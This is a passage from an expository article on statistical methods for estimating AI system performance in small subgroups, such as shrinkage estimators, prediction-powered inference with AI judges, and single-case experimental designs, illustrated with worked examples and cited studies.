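An evaluator has to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the data. Fogliato and colleagues take the average squared gap between the groups' direct scores and their predictions, then subtract the average sampling variance, which is the part due to test noise. If the average squared gap is 0.030 and the average sampling variance is 0.020, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is 0.010. If the sampling variance is as large as the squared gap or larger, they set $\sigma^2$ to zero and use each group's prediction as its estimate.

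The sampling variance $d$ is harder to estimate. When all six answers for a group are right, the usual estimate is zero, like the width of the textbook interval. Then $\gamma$ becomes 1 and the group's score stays at 100%, even though this group badly needs shrinkage.

Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a single case is about equally noisy in every group. They pool the groups to estimate one per-case variance, then divide it by each group's size to get $d$. With a per-case variance of 0.16, a group of six cases has a $d$ of 0.027, and six right answers out of six shrink from 100% to about 85% in the example above. In their tests, the pooled variance also gave intervals for the direct estimates with close to the intended coverage, while intervals from separately estimated variances missed the true value too often.

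Kawano and colleagues point out another weakness of the model, which is that it assumes the direct estimates have roughly normal errors and the regression describes the groups well. Both assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. A normal curve poorly describes a score that can take only seven values.

### Early versions for AI systems

Between 2021 and 2024, several teams applied the same idea to AI systems. They differed mainly in what they chose to model.

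Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied medical models that give each patient a risk score. They modelled how the distribution of scores depends on the patient's demographic group, other measurements and whether the patient had the condition. They then simulated many scores for each group from the fitted distribution and used them to compute the usual metrics, such as the false positive rate. One fitted model therefore yields every metric. The method needs a numerical score from the system and a true yes-or-no outcome for each patient, which rules out most uses of chatbots.

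Miller and colleagues tested it on simulated heart-risk patients, with true values taken from a population of five million, and on 96,229 real hospital admissions of people with diabetes. In all six simulated settings, at least one of their models was more accurate than the direct estimates, and the gains were largest in the smallest groups. But when the true scores depended on combinations of attributes, a model that left out those combinations was much less accurate than the direct estimates. They therefore advise checking each model against held-out data and using the direct estimate where the model fits badly.

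Herlihy and colleagues modelled the metric instead of the patient's score, so their method also works for systems without scores. In their structured regression, the direct estimate of each group's accuracy, or error rate, is one observation. The regression minimises

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{d_a}\left(\beta_0 + \beta^{\top} x_a - z_a\right)^2 + \kappa \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The left-hand sum measures how far the fitted values lie from the direct estimates, with less weight on noisy groups. The right-hand sum penalizes large coefficients, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the diabetes data, $x_a$ has an indicator for each of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, 10 indicators for the separate attributes, and 7 clinical features such as the number of recent hospital stays. Without a penalty, the regression can reproduce every direct estimate exactly, while a very large penalty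 makes it give every group the same average. Cross-validation is used to choose a $\kappa$ between these extremes.

The team treated 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. Structured regression, a James–Stein estimator and a simple two-level model were all substantially more accurate than both the direct estimates and the method of Miller and colleagues, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. The three had similar accuracy, though structured regression was slightly more accurate in small groups. Its intervals were also up to 20% narrower than the standard ones while keeping the intended coverage. The intervals from the method of Miller and colleagues were narrower still, but they contained the true value much less often than they should have.

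The regression can also test whether a group does worse than the separate effects of its attributes, such as race and sex, would predict. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 recordings from 105 people. Error rates were highest for Black men. When the team treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of an extra effect of race and sex in combination. When they averaged the results for each speaker, separate effects of race and sex were enough to explain the differences. However, 105 speakers were too few to rule out a combined effect.

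Fogliato and colleagues estimated how accurate a language model is on each topic of a question set. They used a flexible regression to predict the accuracy from the model's identity, its confidence in its answers and the text of the topic description, then combined the prediction with the direct estimate using the Fay–Herriot weight. This is an *empirical Bayes* method because they estimated $\sigma^2$ from the data. It needs many groups, and their datasets had from 40 to more than 200.

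The experiments covered four small language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, with the sampling repeated 1,000 times. On average, the mixture's mean squared error was about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The intervals were about 20% narrower, and most had coverage of at least 90%. Removing predictors one at a time showed that the model's identity and its confidence mattered most, while the topic descriptions hardly mattered. Results on free-form tasks were more mixed. The error on one reading-comprehension set fell by more than half, but on tasks from the large BIG-bench collection the direct estimate was slightly better than the mixture. The regression was about 20 times worse than the direct estimate on those tasks, and it still had some influence on the mixture.

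*SureMap* (2024) chooses the amount of shrinkage differently. Its method describes the true scores of all groups with one normal distribution and tunes that distribution with *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula that estimates the mean squared error without knowing the truth. For a Fay–Herriot mixture of a direct estimate $z$ and a fixed prediction $p$, the formula is

$$(1-\gamma)^2(z-p)^2 + (2\gamma-1)\,d,$$

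averaged over the groups. Every quantity in it is known or estimated, so a computer can try many amounts of shrinkage and keep the best. In the tests, which covered speech recognition and tables of personal data, the method did as well as strong alternatives when it used one organisation's data, and clearly better in some settings with overlapping attributes such as race and sex. It improved further when several organisations contributed results, even if there were only two of them. This matters for groups that are small everywhere. One hospital may have three patients with a disease and another may have four, and a joint analysis does not have to assume that the system works equally well in both hospitals.

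### Correcting cheap predictions with a few real labels

The methods so far draw on other groups, but a group's own unlabelled cases can also help if something predicts their labels. Human grading is slow and expensive, while an AI judge can mark a very large number of answers for little money. Kawano and colleagues paid about six dollars to have an AI judge score every response in the PRISM data. These marks contain errors, and prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct for them.

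Suppose an AI tutor gave 200 answers to deaf pupils. An AI judge marks all of them and accepts 85%. A teacher marks a random 20 and accepts 75%, whereas the judge accepted 90% of the same 20. The judge was therefore 15 points too generous on the answers that both marked, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 15 = 70%. In symbols, with $f$ for the judge's mark and $y$ for the teacher's,

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_j}_{\text{judge's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_j - f_j)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

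The estimate has no bias, however wrong the judge is, as long as the teacher's cases are a random sample. The judge's quality affects the variance. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, almost all the variance comes from the correction, which contributes $\operatorname{Var}(y-f)/n$. The direct estimate, which uses the teacher's marks alone, has variance $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$. A judge who nearly always agrees with the teacher makes $y-f$ almost constant, so 20 labels can give a very precise estimate.

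A bad judge makes the estimate worse than using no judge. If the tutor is right 80% of the time, the teacher's marks have a variance of 0.16. A judge that accepts 80% of answers at random has the same variance, and since its marks are unrelated to the teacher's, the two variances add up to 0.32. With 20 labels, the typical error rises from about 9 percentage points to about 13. When the judge's marks vary as much as the teacher's, the method helps only if the correlation between the two is above one half. Li and Ignatiadis note that if the predictions vary more widely than the labels, there is no limit to how much worse the estimate can get.

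The remedy is to scale the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the teacher's average on the labelled cases. The bracket shows whether the judge rates those cases higher or lower than usual, and $\lambda$ sets how much to adjust for that. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the direct estimate, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is plain prediction-powered inference. The best value of $\lambda$ is the covariance of $y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. If the judge is useless, the covariance is zero, so $\lambda$ is zero and the result is the direct estimate. With a useful judge, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the direct estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the teacher's. At a correlation of 0.6, 20 labels give about the same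 precision as 31 labels would without the judge.

Survey statisticians had both formulas long before AI judges existed. Kawano and colleagues explain that plain prediction-powered inference is the difference estimator from survey statistics and that the tuned version is equivalent to the generalized regression estimator.

Tuning can cause problems when labels are very few, because the evaluator must estimate $\lambda$ as well. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) found that choosing $\lambda$ from the same few labels that correct the judge makes the errors look smaller than they are. In their simulations, the intervals were too narrow, and fixing $\lambda$ at 1 raised the coverage again. Kawano and colleagues instead estimate one $\lambda$ for all groups together, which is much more stable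 than estimating a separate value for a group with ten labels.

### Learning from other groups how the judge goes wrong

Emmenegger and colleagues asked whether other groups' labels could improve the judge itself. Their first idea, to measure how much the judge overmarks on average across all groups and subtract that from every mark, does not help. Subtracting 10 points from every mark lowers the judge's average over all cases and its average over the labelled cases by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't help either, because the best $\lambda$ already makes that adjustment. Other groups can help only if the relationship between the judge's marks and the correct marks is curved. For example, a judge might tell terrible answers from passable ones but give passable and excellent answers nearly the same mark.

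Their method fits such a curve to the labelled cases of all other groups, requiring only that a higher mark from the judge never translates into a lower human score. It then applies the curve to the target group and corrects the result with that group's own labels. If the judge makes different mistakes on this group, the curve will be less useful and the interval wider, but the group's own labels still remove the bias. A second version combines this curve with one fitted to the target group, in case the groups differ too much, but it needs more labels to work well.

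The team applied the method to three language models' answers about the 2024 US election, to see whether an answer's meaning changed when the user mentioned a race or a political party. This gave 72 comparisons with 186 questions each, and the team collected human ratings for 40 questions per comparison, 14,400 ratings in all. To test the method where the true values were known, they used one AI model in place of the human raters and a weaker one as the judge. In that test, the shared curve gave the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. It also gave the narrowest intervals with real raters, but the team could not check the errors or the coverage there because the true values are unknown.

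Li and Ignatiadis combine prediction-powered inference with shrinkage. They compute the tuned estimate for each group and then pull it toward the AI's average prediction for the same group, using a weight of the same form as $\gamma$. With a fixed number of labels, prediction-powered inference alone always leaves some noise unless the outcome is perfectly predictable. The AI's average prediction has almost no noise when it covers many cases, but it may be biased, so combining the two balances noise against bias. The weight comes from a version of Stein's formula that accounts for both estimates using the same predictions.

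They tested the method by estimating many averages in parallel from Amazon reviews, 20% of which were labelled. They used an off-the-shelf language model as the predictor in one test, and the same model after further training on the task in the other.

| Estimate | Error, off-the-shelf predictor | Error, trained predictor | Better than direct, off-the-shelf / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
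| AI predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 31% / 75% |
| Plain prediction-powered | 11.1 | 7.6 | 62% / 70% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 10.6 | 6.3 | 70% / 76% |
| Tuned, then shrunk | 8.5 | 3.3 | 71% / 81% |

The errors are mean squared errors in thousandths. Using the AI's predictions alone beat both prediction-powered estimates with the trained predictor but was the worst choice with the off-the-shelf one. The combined method was best with both predictors. This is its main advantage, since an evaluator rarely knows in advance how good the predictor is. But even with the trained predictor, about one average in five was no closer to the truth than the direct estimate (last column).

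### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano and colleagues combined these lines of work in September 2026. Their method, *prediction-powered smoothing*, is a Fay–Herriot model in which $z$ is each group's tuned prediction-powered estimate and $d$ is the variance of that estimate. The method therefore uses auxiliary information, meaning data available for every case that helps predict the outcome, twice. Case by case, this information makes the group's own estimate less noisy, which lowers $d$. Averaged over the group, it serves as $x$ in the regression and improves the prediction for the group, which lowers $\sigma^2$.

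In the earlier example, $d = 0.025$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ gave a typical error of about 8.5 points. A judge whose marks correlate at 0.6 with the true ones cuts $d$ to 0.016 and the typical error to about 7.8 points. If the group's average mark also predicts its true score to within 5 points instead of 10, $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0025 and the typical error drops to about 4.6 points.

A second version of the method uses the hierarchy of the groups. It replaces the single departure $v$ for each group with one for each level, such as the benchmark and the task type within it. A group then shares information mainly with the groups closest to it in the hierarchy. If the categories at some level do not differ, the estimated variance of that level is nearly zero and the level has almost no effect.

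To test this, the team used records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, to estimate how accurate Microsoft's phi-4 is on each of 34 types of task. The full set of 9,324 questions gave them the true accuracies to compare the estimates against. They sampled 932 questions, about 27 per type, estimated the 34 accuracies, and repeated this 100 times.

They compared three kinds of auxiliary information, all from models older than phi-4. The first two were whether a small model specialised in mathematics had answered the question correctly and whether a small general model had. These correlated with phi-4's results at only 0.31 and 0.33. The third was the question's past difficulty, measured as the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly, which correlated at 0.61.

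The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) as the team added the parts of the method one at a time.

| Estimate | Mathematics model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shrunk toward the overall average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| With the tuned prediction-powered estimate as input | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| With the auxiliary's group average in the regression | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
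| With the task hierarchy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With past difficulty, the error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9, nearly as low as the 5.6 points that direct estimates reached with twice as many labels. Mean squared error fell by about 47%. With the mathematics model it fell by 23%, less than the average reduction that Fogliato and colleagues reported for their method. Coverage stayed between 93% and 95% for every estimator.

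Pooling alone accounts for very little of this improvement. Pulling the 34 results toward their common average, with no other information, lowered the error by less than a fifth of a point. This is probably because accuracy differs so much from one type of task to another that the overall average is a poor guess for any of them. In the formula, $\sigma^2$ is then large and $\gamma$ is close to 1, so the estimates hardly move. When past difficulty was the auxiliary information, nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the two steps that used it.

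In the same experiment, weak predictors increased the error when prediction-powered inference was used without tuning. The error was 10.6 points with the mathematics model and 10.5 with the general one, compared with 8.2 with no predictor. Tuning set $\lambda$ to about a third and reduced the errors to 8.0 and 8.2. With past difficulty as the predictor, the best $\lambda$ was close to 1, and tuning made no difference.

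The two weak predictors were about equally good at predicting single questions, but the general model's group averages reduced the error much more. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were wrong for whole types of task. Adding the hierarchy corrected much of this. An evaluator choosing between two AI judges should therefore consider whether each gets the differences between groups right, as well as how often it agrees with human graders on single answers. A judge that is reliable for most pupils but too harsh on the writing of deaf pupils would get those differences wrong.

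A second test used the PRISM chatbot ratings, grouped by language model and type of conversation. An AI judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with users' ratings of single responses but at 0.93 with the group averages. With about 108 ratings per group, direct estimates were off by 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. The tuned prediction-powered estimates, which used the judge case by case, were off by 2.4. Shrinking them toward predictions from the judge's scores and simple facts about each response, such as its length, reduced the error to 1.5. In the one sample examined in detail, the average interval narrowed from 15 points to 7 for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, which also had the least satisfied users.

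The hierarchy always helped on the leaderboard. On PRISM, it helped when the judge's score was the only predictor, but it reduced accuracy once the model included the facts about the responses. Evaluators therefore have to compare several versions of the method on their own data, and Kawano and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation for doing so.

### How small the groups can be

The evidence is best for groups with about 15 to 100 labels. The smallest task type on the leaderboard had about 15. Herlihy and colleagues included diabetes subgroups of fewer than 10 patients and found the largest gains in small groups. But those patients had the same disease as everyone else in the data and had used similar hospitals, so results from the other groups were a reasonable guide. People with an ultra-rare disease may have far less in common with the rest of a test set.

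In principle, the method extends to groups with no labelled cases at all. The variance $d$ is then effectively infinite, $\gamma$ is zero, and the estimate is the regression's prediction. An evaluator could use the number of published case reports on a disease, and a diagnostic system's results on related diseases, to predict the system's accuracy on a disease it has not been tested on. Kawano and colleagues mention this use and say that nobody yet knows when such predictions are reliable. The prediction would contain no evidence from patients with the disease, but it would at least help the evaluator decide which diseases to test first.

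## When does using other groups' data hide a failure?

Using other groups' data hides a failure when the failing group differs from the others in a way that the evaluator's predictors miss. In the earlier example, a group scored 50% on ten test cases, the other groups' results predicted 80%, and combining the two gave 71%. If the group's low score was bad luck and its true score is 75%, the combined estimate is much closer to the truth than the group's own result. But if the true score is 50%, the combined estimate is 21 points too high and hides how often the system fails for that group.

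### Which groups gain and which lose

Let $\delta$ be the distance between a group's true score and its prediction. Over repeated tests, the shrunk estimate has a bias of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ and a variance of $\gamma^2 d$, while the direct estimate has no bias and a variance of $d$. Comparing the two mean squared errors shows that shrinkage makes a group's estimate more accurate only if

$$\delta^2 < 2\sigma^2 + d.$$

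In the example, the right-hand side is $0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045$, so shrinkage reduces the typical error for groups whose true score is within about 21 points of their prediction and increases it for groups further away. For the group with a true score of 50%, the typical error is 22 points with shrinkage and 16 without. If true scores scatter around their predictions as the model assumes, only about 3% of groups are that far away. But the ones whose true scores are far below their predictions are the groups the evaluation was meant to find.

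Shrinkage also changes how often an evaluator notices a problem. Suppose she investigates every group whose estimate is below 70%. With ten cases and the weight fixed at 0.29, a group with a true score of 50% is investigated 83% of the time using the direct estimate, but only 38% of the time using the shrunk one. A group with a true score of 80% is investigated needlessly 12% of the time using the direct estimate and less than 1% of the time using the shrunk one. With 32 such groups, the direct estimate produces about four false alarms per audit, and the shrunk one produces about one every five audits. If an investigation means testing twenty more people, and the possible failure is a missed diagnosis, the direct estimate is better for deciding which groups to investigate.

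The James–Stein estimator has the same weakness. According to *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), the estimator does much worse than the direct estimates for groups whose values are far from the rest. Such outliers also reduce the benefit for the other groups. In the Fay–Herriot model, one group far from its prediction raises the estimate of $\sigma^2$, so the model shrinks the other groups' scores less and leaves more noise in them.

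In the speech-recognition study by Herlihy and colleagues, structured regression lowered the high error rate estimates for Black men toward the average. It lowered them further when the team averaged the results for each speaker, which left fewer independent results. Nobody knows the true error rates, so the adjustment may have removed noise or hidden part of a real disparity.

### When is it plausible that groups are alike?

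The Fay–Herriot model assumes that all groups' departures from their predictions come from the same normal distribution. This means that once the evaluator has accounted for the known predictors, she has no reason to expect any particular group to fall further below its prediction than another. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. The assumption matters less as a group's own cases accumulate, but a disease with 38 known patients may never have enough cases.

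Whether other students' results can predict how well an AI tutor serves disabled students depends on the tool as well as the disability. If the tutor takes typed answers to arithmetic questions, students with speech impairments may well fare like other students with similar reading and writing skills. If it takes spoken answers, results from students with other disabilities are a poor guide to how it will serve them. Combinations of disabilities are a particular problem. If a tutor offers captions for deaf students and audio for blind ones, a model that adds up the separate effects of deafness and blindness would predict a tolerable score for deaf-blind students, even though they might be able to use neither.

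How accurately a language model diagnoses a rare disease plausibly depends partly on how much researchers have published about the disease and how distinctive its symptoms are. Results for one well-described metabolic disease could therefore be a reasonable guide to results for another with a similar number of case reports. This assumption is weaker for a disease that closely resembles a common one, because the model may name the common disease every time, which the number of case reports would not predict.

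### Ways to limit the damage

An evaluator who knows why a group might differ can add a measure of that reason to the regression as a predictor. In the example, if adding a measure of each disease's distinctiveness lowered the prediction from 80% to 60%, the estimate would fall from 71% to 57%. But extra predictors can make estimates worse. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, a model with many combinations of attributes did worse than a simple one when the true pattern was simple. A regression on only 13 disability categories can support very few predictors.

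A hierarchy of groups helps if it reflects how the system fails. Medical classifications often sort diseases by organ or cause, but a diagnostic system's errors may depend more on which diseases look alike. The evaluator should choose the hierarchy before seeing the scores. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) shows that shrinking toward a point chosen from the observed data, without reliable knowledge of the true value, will probably increase the error. An evaluator makes this mistake by seeing a low score and then looking for "similar" groups that also scored low. Shrinking toward an average or regression over all groups, using a rule fixed in advance, is much safer.

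She can also use a *limited translation* estimator, which caps how far the model may move an estimate. The cap limits the largest error for any one group but reduces average accuracy somewhat. If the cap is one standard error of the direct estimate, which is 16 points in the example, the model can raise the 50% score to at most 66%. For a group with a true score of 50%, the typical error is then about 19 points, compared with 22 for full shrinkage and 16 for the direct estimate.

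The simplest safeguard is to report both results with their intervals, so that readers can see how much the other groups' data changed the score. Here, the results are 50% (24% to 76%) from the group's own ten cases and 71% (55% to 88%) with other groups' data. A large difference between the two is a reason to test more people, but it doesn't prove a failure. In this example, even if the statistical model is correct, about one group in nine would have a result from its own cases at least 30 points from its prediction. Reporting both also helps with comparisons, because the group's apparent gap from the predicted 80% is 30 points using only its own cases and 9 points with other groups' data. Miller and colleagues add that pooled estimates are correlated because they share data, which complicates measuring the gap between two groups.

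### Borrowing that adapts to the data

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) presents a method that estimates how much to borrow for each predictor separately. The paper applies it to students' test scores, but the same statistical problem arises with an AI system's scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement, publishes a group's average in a state only if it sampled at least 62 students from the group. In some years, this rule has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published average in more than 40 states.

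The standard model in their comparison gives each state its own overall level but assumes that the gaps between groups are the same in every state. Their method gives state $s$ its own coefficient for every predictor $k$:

$$\beta_{s,k} \sim N(\mu_k, \tau_k^2).$$

The more a predictor's coefficient varies across states, the larger the estimated $\tau_k^2$ and the less each state's estimate borrows from the others. The method can therefore borrow the effect of family income across states without also borrowing a racial gap.

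To test it, Yavuz and Kaplan built a synthetic population of eighth-grade mathematics students with known group averages. They chose the ten states most typical of the country and the ten least typical, drew 100 samples from each set, and estimated averages for groups below the 62-student threshold. The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the typical states and 50% of the time in the atypical ones. The adaptive method's intervals contained it 93% of the time in both. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the standard model's intervals contained the true average 2% of the time and its average error was 19 points, compared with 95% and 7 points for the adaptive method.

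The adaptive method was nevertheless less accurate on average, even in the atypical states, where its average error was 10.7 points compared with the standard model's 7.5. The very smallest groups account for most of this difference:

| Students sampled from the group | Standard model's average error | Adaptive method's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| More than 3, up to 10 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
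| More than 10, up to 30 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The results for groups of three or fewer students make the standard model look better than it is, because the synthetic population placed those groups' true averages close to the national ones. But with so few students, any method would have little evidence that a group is different. The adaptive method's precision also improved with sample size at about the same rate as the direct estimate's, so in this simulation its intervals covered the true values at the stated rate, but it was no more precise than using the group's own data alone.

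The gain was clearer in real data from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Yavuz and Kaplan used the 2018 mathematics scores of 571,251 students in 78 countries, divided into 234 groups by country and immigration status. Students born abroad to foreign-born parents scored 96 points higher than native students in the United Arab Emirates and 91 points lower in another country, but the standard model had to fit one immigration effect to all countries. For groups of 30 students or fewer, the standard model's intervals were about 6 points wide on average and overlapped the direct estimate's interval only 34% of the time. The adaptive method's intervals were 79 points wide, compared with 109 for the direct estimates, and overlapped them 97% of the time. Overlap is a lenient test because wide intervals overlap easily and the direct estimates are noisy.

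An ordinary hierarchical model that let every effect vary by country did almost as well as the new method, so the improvement came from dropping the assumption of equal gaps. Evaluators can do that with standard software. With only 10 or 20 areas, the data provide less information about how much the effects vary, so the modeller's prior assumptions about this variation matter more.

### Checking an estimator without knowing the truth

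An evaluator must choose among these options without knowing the true scores. A natural approach is cross-validation. She splits each group's labelled cases at random into, say, five parts, fits a candidate estimator to four of them, and compares its estimate with the direct estimate from the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives the naive score:

$$S_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\theta^{(-k)} - z^{(k)}\right)^2.$$

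Here $\hat\theta^{(-k)}$ is the candidate's estimate without part $k$, and $z^{(k)}$ is the direct estimate from part $k$ alone.

This score overstates the candidate's error because the held-out estimate is also noisy. Suppose a group has 25 labels and a per-case variance of 0.16. Each held-out part has five cases, so its direct estimate has a variance of 0.032, or a typical error of about 18 points. If the candidate's own typical error is 6 points, the error estimated from this score will be about 19 points.

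Kawano and colleagues remove this noise in two steps. They begin with a correction that Dong and Li published earlier in 2026. It subtracts the variance of the five held-out estimates around their own average and adds twice their covariance with the five fitted estimates. This does not remove the chance error that all five parts share. If the 25 cases happened to be easy, all five held-out estimates will tend to be too high, and the differences between them will not show this. The score then favours estimators that stay close to the sample. It is too low by $d$ for the direct estimate and too high by $d$ for an estimate that ignores the labels, where $d$ is again the direct estimate's variance.

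The second step removes this remaining bias:

$$S_{\text{debiased}} = S_{\text{adjusted}} - d + 2\operatorname{Cov}(z, \hat\theta).$$

The covariance measures how closely the candidate follows the direct estimate. For a Fay–Herriot estimate it is about $\gamma d$, and formulas have also been derived for the other estimators.

They tested the score on the PRISM chatbot ratings, using one sample of 6,837 ratings and seven candidate estimators. The table compares each candidate's score with its true typical error over 100 samples, both in points on the 100-point rating scale.

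| Candidate | Debiased score, one sample | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, AI judge and facts about the response | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Smoothed with hierarchy, judge and facts | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Smoothed with hierarchy, judge only | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, judge and facts | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed, judge only | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, judge only | 2.75 | 2.42 |
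| Direct | 2.90 | 2.51 |

The debiased score ranked all seven candidates in the same order as their true error, although it made the best one look better than it was. Over 100 samples, the rank correlation averaged 0.89. The naive score ranked the candidates almost as well (0.88), since it adds roughly the same noise to all of them, but it put the chosen estimator's error at four times the true value, while the debiased score was only 7% too high. Splitting the labels into two independent halves, one for fitting and one for checking, overstated the error by a factor of 2.6 and ranked the candidates less well. The main benefit of the debiased score is therefore that the evaluator can use it to judge whether she has enough labels.

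This evidence comes from groups with about 108 labels each. A group with six labels could barely fill five parts. In the leaderboard experiment, the accuracy figures for each sample exclude any group whose sampled labels all agreed. The PRISM score also weights groups by traffic, so an estimator can get the best score while badly misjudging a small group, which is the original problem with shrinkage. An evaluator who cares about a particular group should check that group's direct estimate as well as the overall score.

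### Biased labels and missing people

Every method so far treats the human labels as correct. Suppose a school tests an AI essay marker by comparing its marks with teachers' marks, and the teachers mark deaf pupils' essays too harshly. An AI marker with the same bias would get a perfect score. Prediction-powered inference would shift estimates based on a fairer marker's marks toward the teachers' error.

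*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". Its experiments measured the gap between groups in image datasets against both clean labels and deliberately corrupted ones. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the apparent gap, measured with corrupted labels, from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who trained the model to close the apparent gap could have made the true gap worse.

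Biased labels can do harm even if only the evaluation data contain them, because developers also use those data to set a system's cutoff. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied a model that classifies breast density in mammograms. In one experiment, the researchers added biased labels for one subgroup to the training data. The results stayed close to normal when they set the cutoff with clean labels, but setting it with biased labels lowered every subgroup's true positive rate by nearly 0.10. When the bias affected the largest subgroup, whose images the model could distinguish from those of other subgroups, that subgroup's rate fell to 0.518.

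A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Herlihy and colleagues used readmission within 30 days to stand in for whether a diabetes patient needed extra care, and they warn that a poor stand-in can worsen existing inequities. If the system did not refer a patient who needed extra care but could not get to a hospital, that decision would be counted as correct.

Unequal selection into the data causes similar problems. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal diagrams to work out when a model that predicts as well as the data allow will remain reliable for the people left out. Its predictions carry over if selection depends only on group membership or the patient's recorded features, and the model uses both. They generally do not carry over if selection also depends on the outcome. A rare-disease registry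 would have this problem if it admitted patients only after a confirmed diagnosis and doctors confirmed textbook cases more readily, and its own data would not reveal the resulting errors. Kawano and colleagues suggest combining such data with a probability sample, but this requires new data rather than a better estimator.

The same paper on disaggregated evaluation recommends weighting the whole population to match a group on some factor, such as the difficulty of the questions, before comparing their scores. If deaf pupils ask an AI tutor harder questions than other pupils, for example, the evaluator would compare their score with what all pupils would score on an equally hard mix. This shows how much of the gap the mix of questions explains, but it can also hide a failure. If the tutor is bad at hard questions because its developers neglected them, the weighted gap may be zero even though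 deaf pupils still get worse answers on average.

### A correct average for a varied group

Even a perfectly accurate group average may be a poor guide to individual members. In the PISA data, students with at least one parent born in the country averaged 442 points and second-generation immigrant students averaged 476. The standard deviation within each group was about 100 points, roughly three times the gap between the averages. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen student from the lower-scoring group would outscore one from the higher-scoring group about 40% of the time.

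An AI tutor that is right 50% of the time for a group of disabled students may be right half the time for each student, or always right for half of them and always wrong for the rest. The group average is the same either way, so an evaluator needs several results from each student to tell the two cases apart.

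## What can be learned from one person at a time?

An evaluator who measures one pupil many times, with an AI tool and without it, can estimate how much the tool helps that pupil without assuming anything about other pupils. Psychologists and special-education researchers call this a *single-case experimental design*. Doctors use a similar design, the *n-of-1 trial*, in which a patient goes through several treatment periods in random order. Both are experiments because the researcher decides when the person gets the treatment, unlike in an ordinary case study.

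This section uses an invented example throughout. Mara is eleven and dyslexic, and her school is considering an AI reading aid that simplifies hard sentences and explains words on request. In each session she reads a new passage of similar difficulty and answers 20 questions about it.

### One person's average effect

In session $t$, Mara would get some score $Y_t(1)$ with the aid and some score $Y_t(0)$ without it. The difference is the aid's effect in that session. Nobody can observe it directly, because she reads each passage under only one condition. A single-case study estimates the average of these differences over $m$ sessions:

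$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[Y_t(1)-Y_t(0)\right].$$

*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) calls this the *average period treatment effect*, to distinguish it from the average over people that an ordinary trial estimates. An average gain of 3 answers over Mara's sessions is about her alone, while the same average over many pupils may describe few of them.

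The estimate applies to later sessions only if the effect is stable and conditions stay similar, as Daza points out, so a result from stories in autumn may not hold for science textbooks in spring.

These designs need a lasting condition and an outcome that the evaluator can measure repeatedly. An AI app that advises someone with a rare muscle disease on how to pace each day could meet both requirements. An AI diagnostic system usually can't, because a patient's disease needs to be identified only once, and a doctor who has seen the right answer cannot forget it.

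### Three designs

The simplest comparison is a stretch of sessions without the aid (phase A) followed by a stretch with it (phase B). If Mara's scores rise, the aid may be responsible, but so may a new teacher or better sleep. A convincing study therefore repeats the change at different times.

In a *withdrawal design*, or ABAB, the evaluator tests Mara without the aid until her scores show a steady pattern, then introduces the aid, takes it away and brings it back. If her scores rise, fall and rise again with these changes, any other cause would have had to coincide with all three. The design works if the aid helps only while it is switched on. It also requires taking away an aid that seems to be working, which her parents may not accept.

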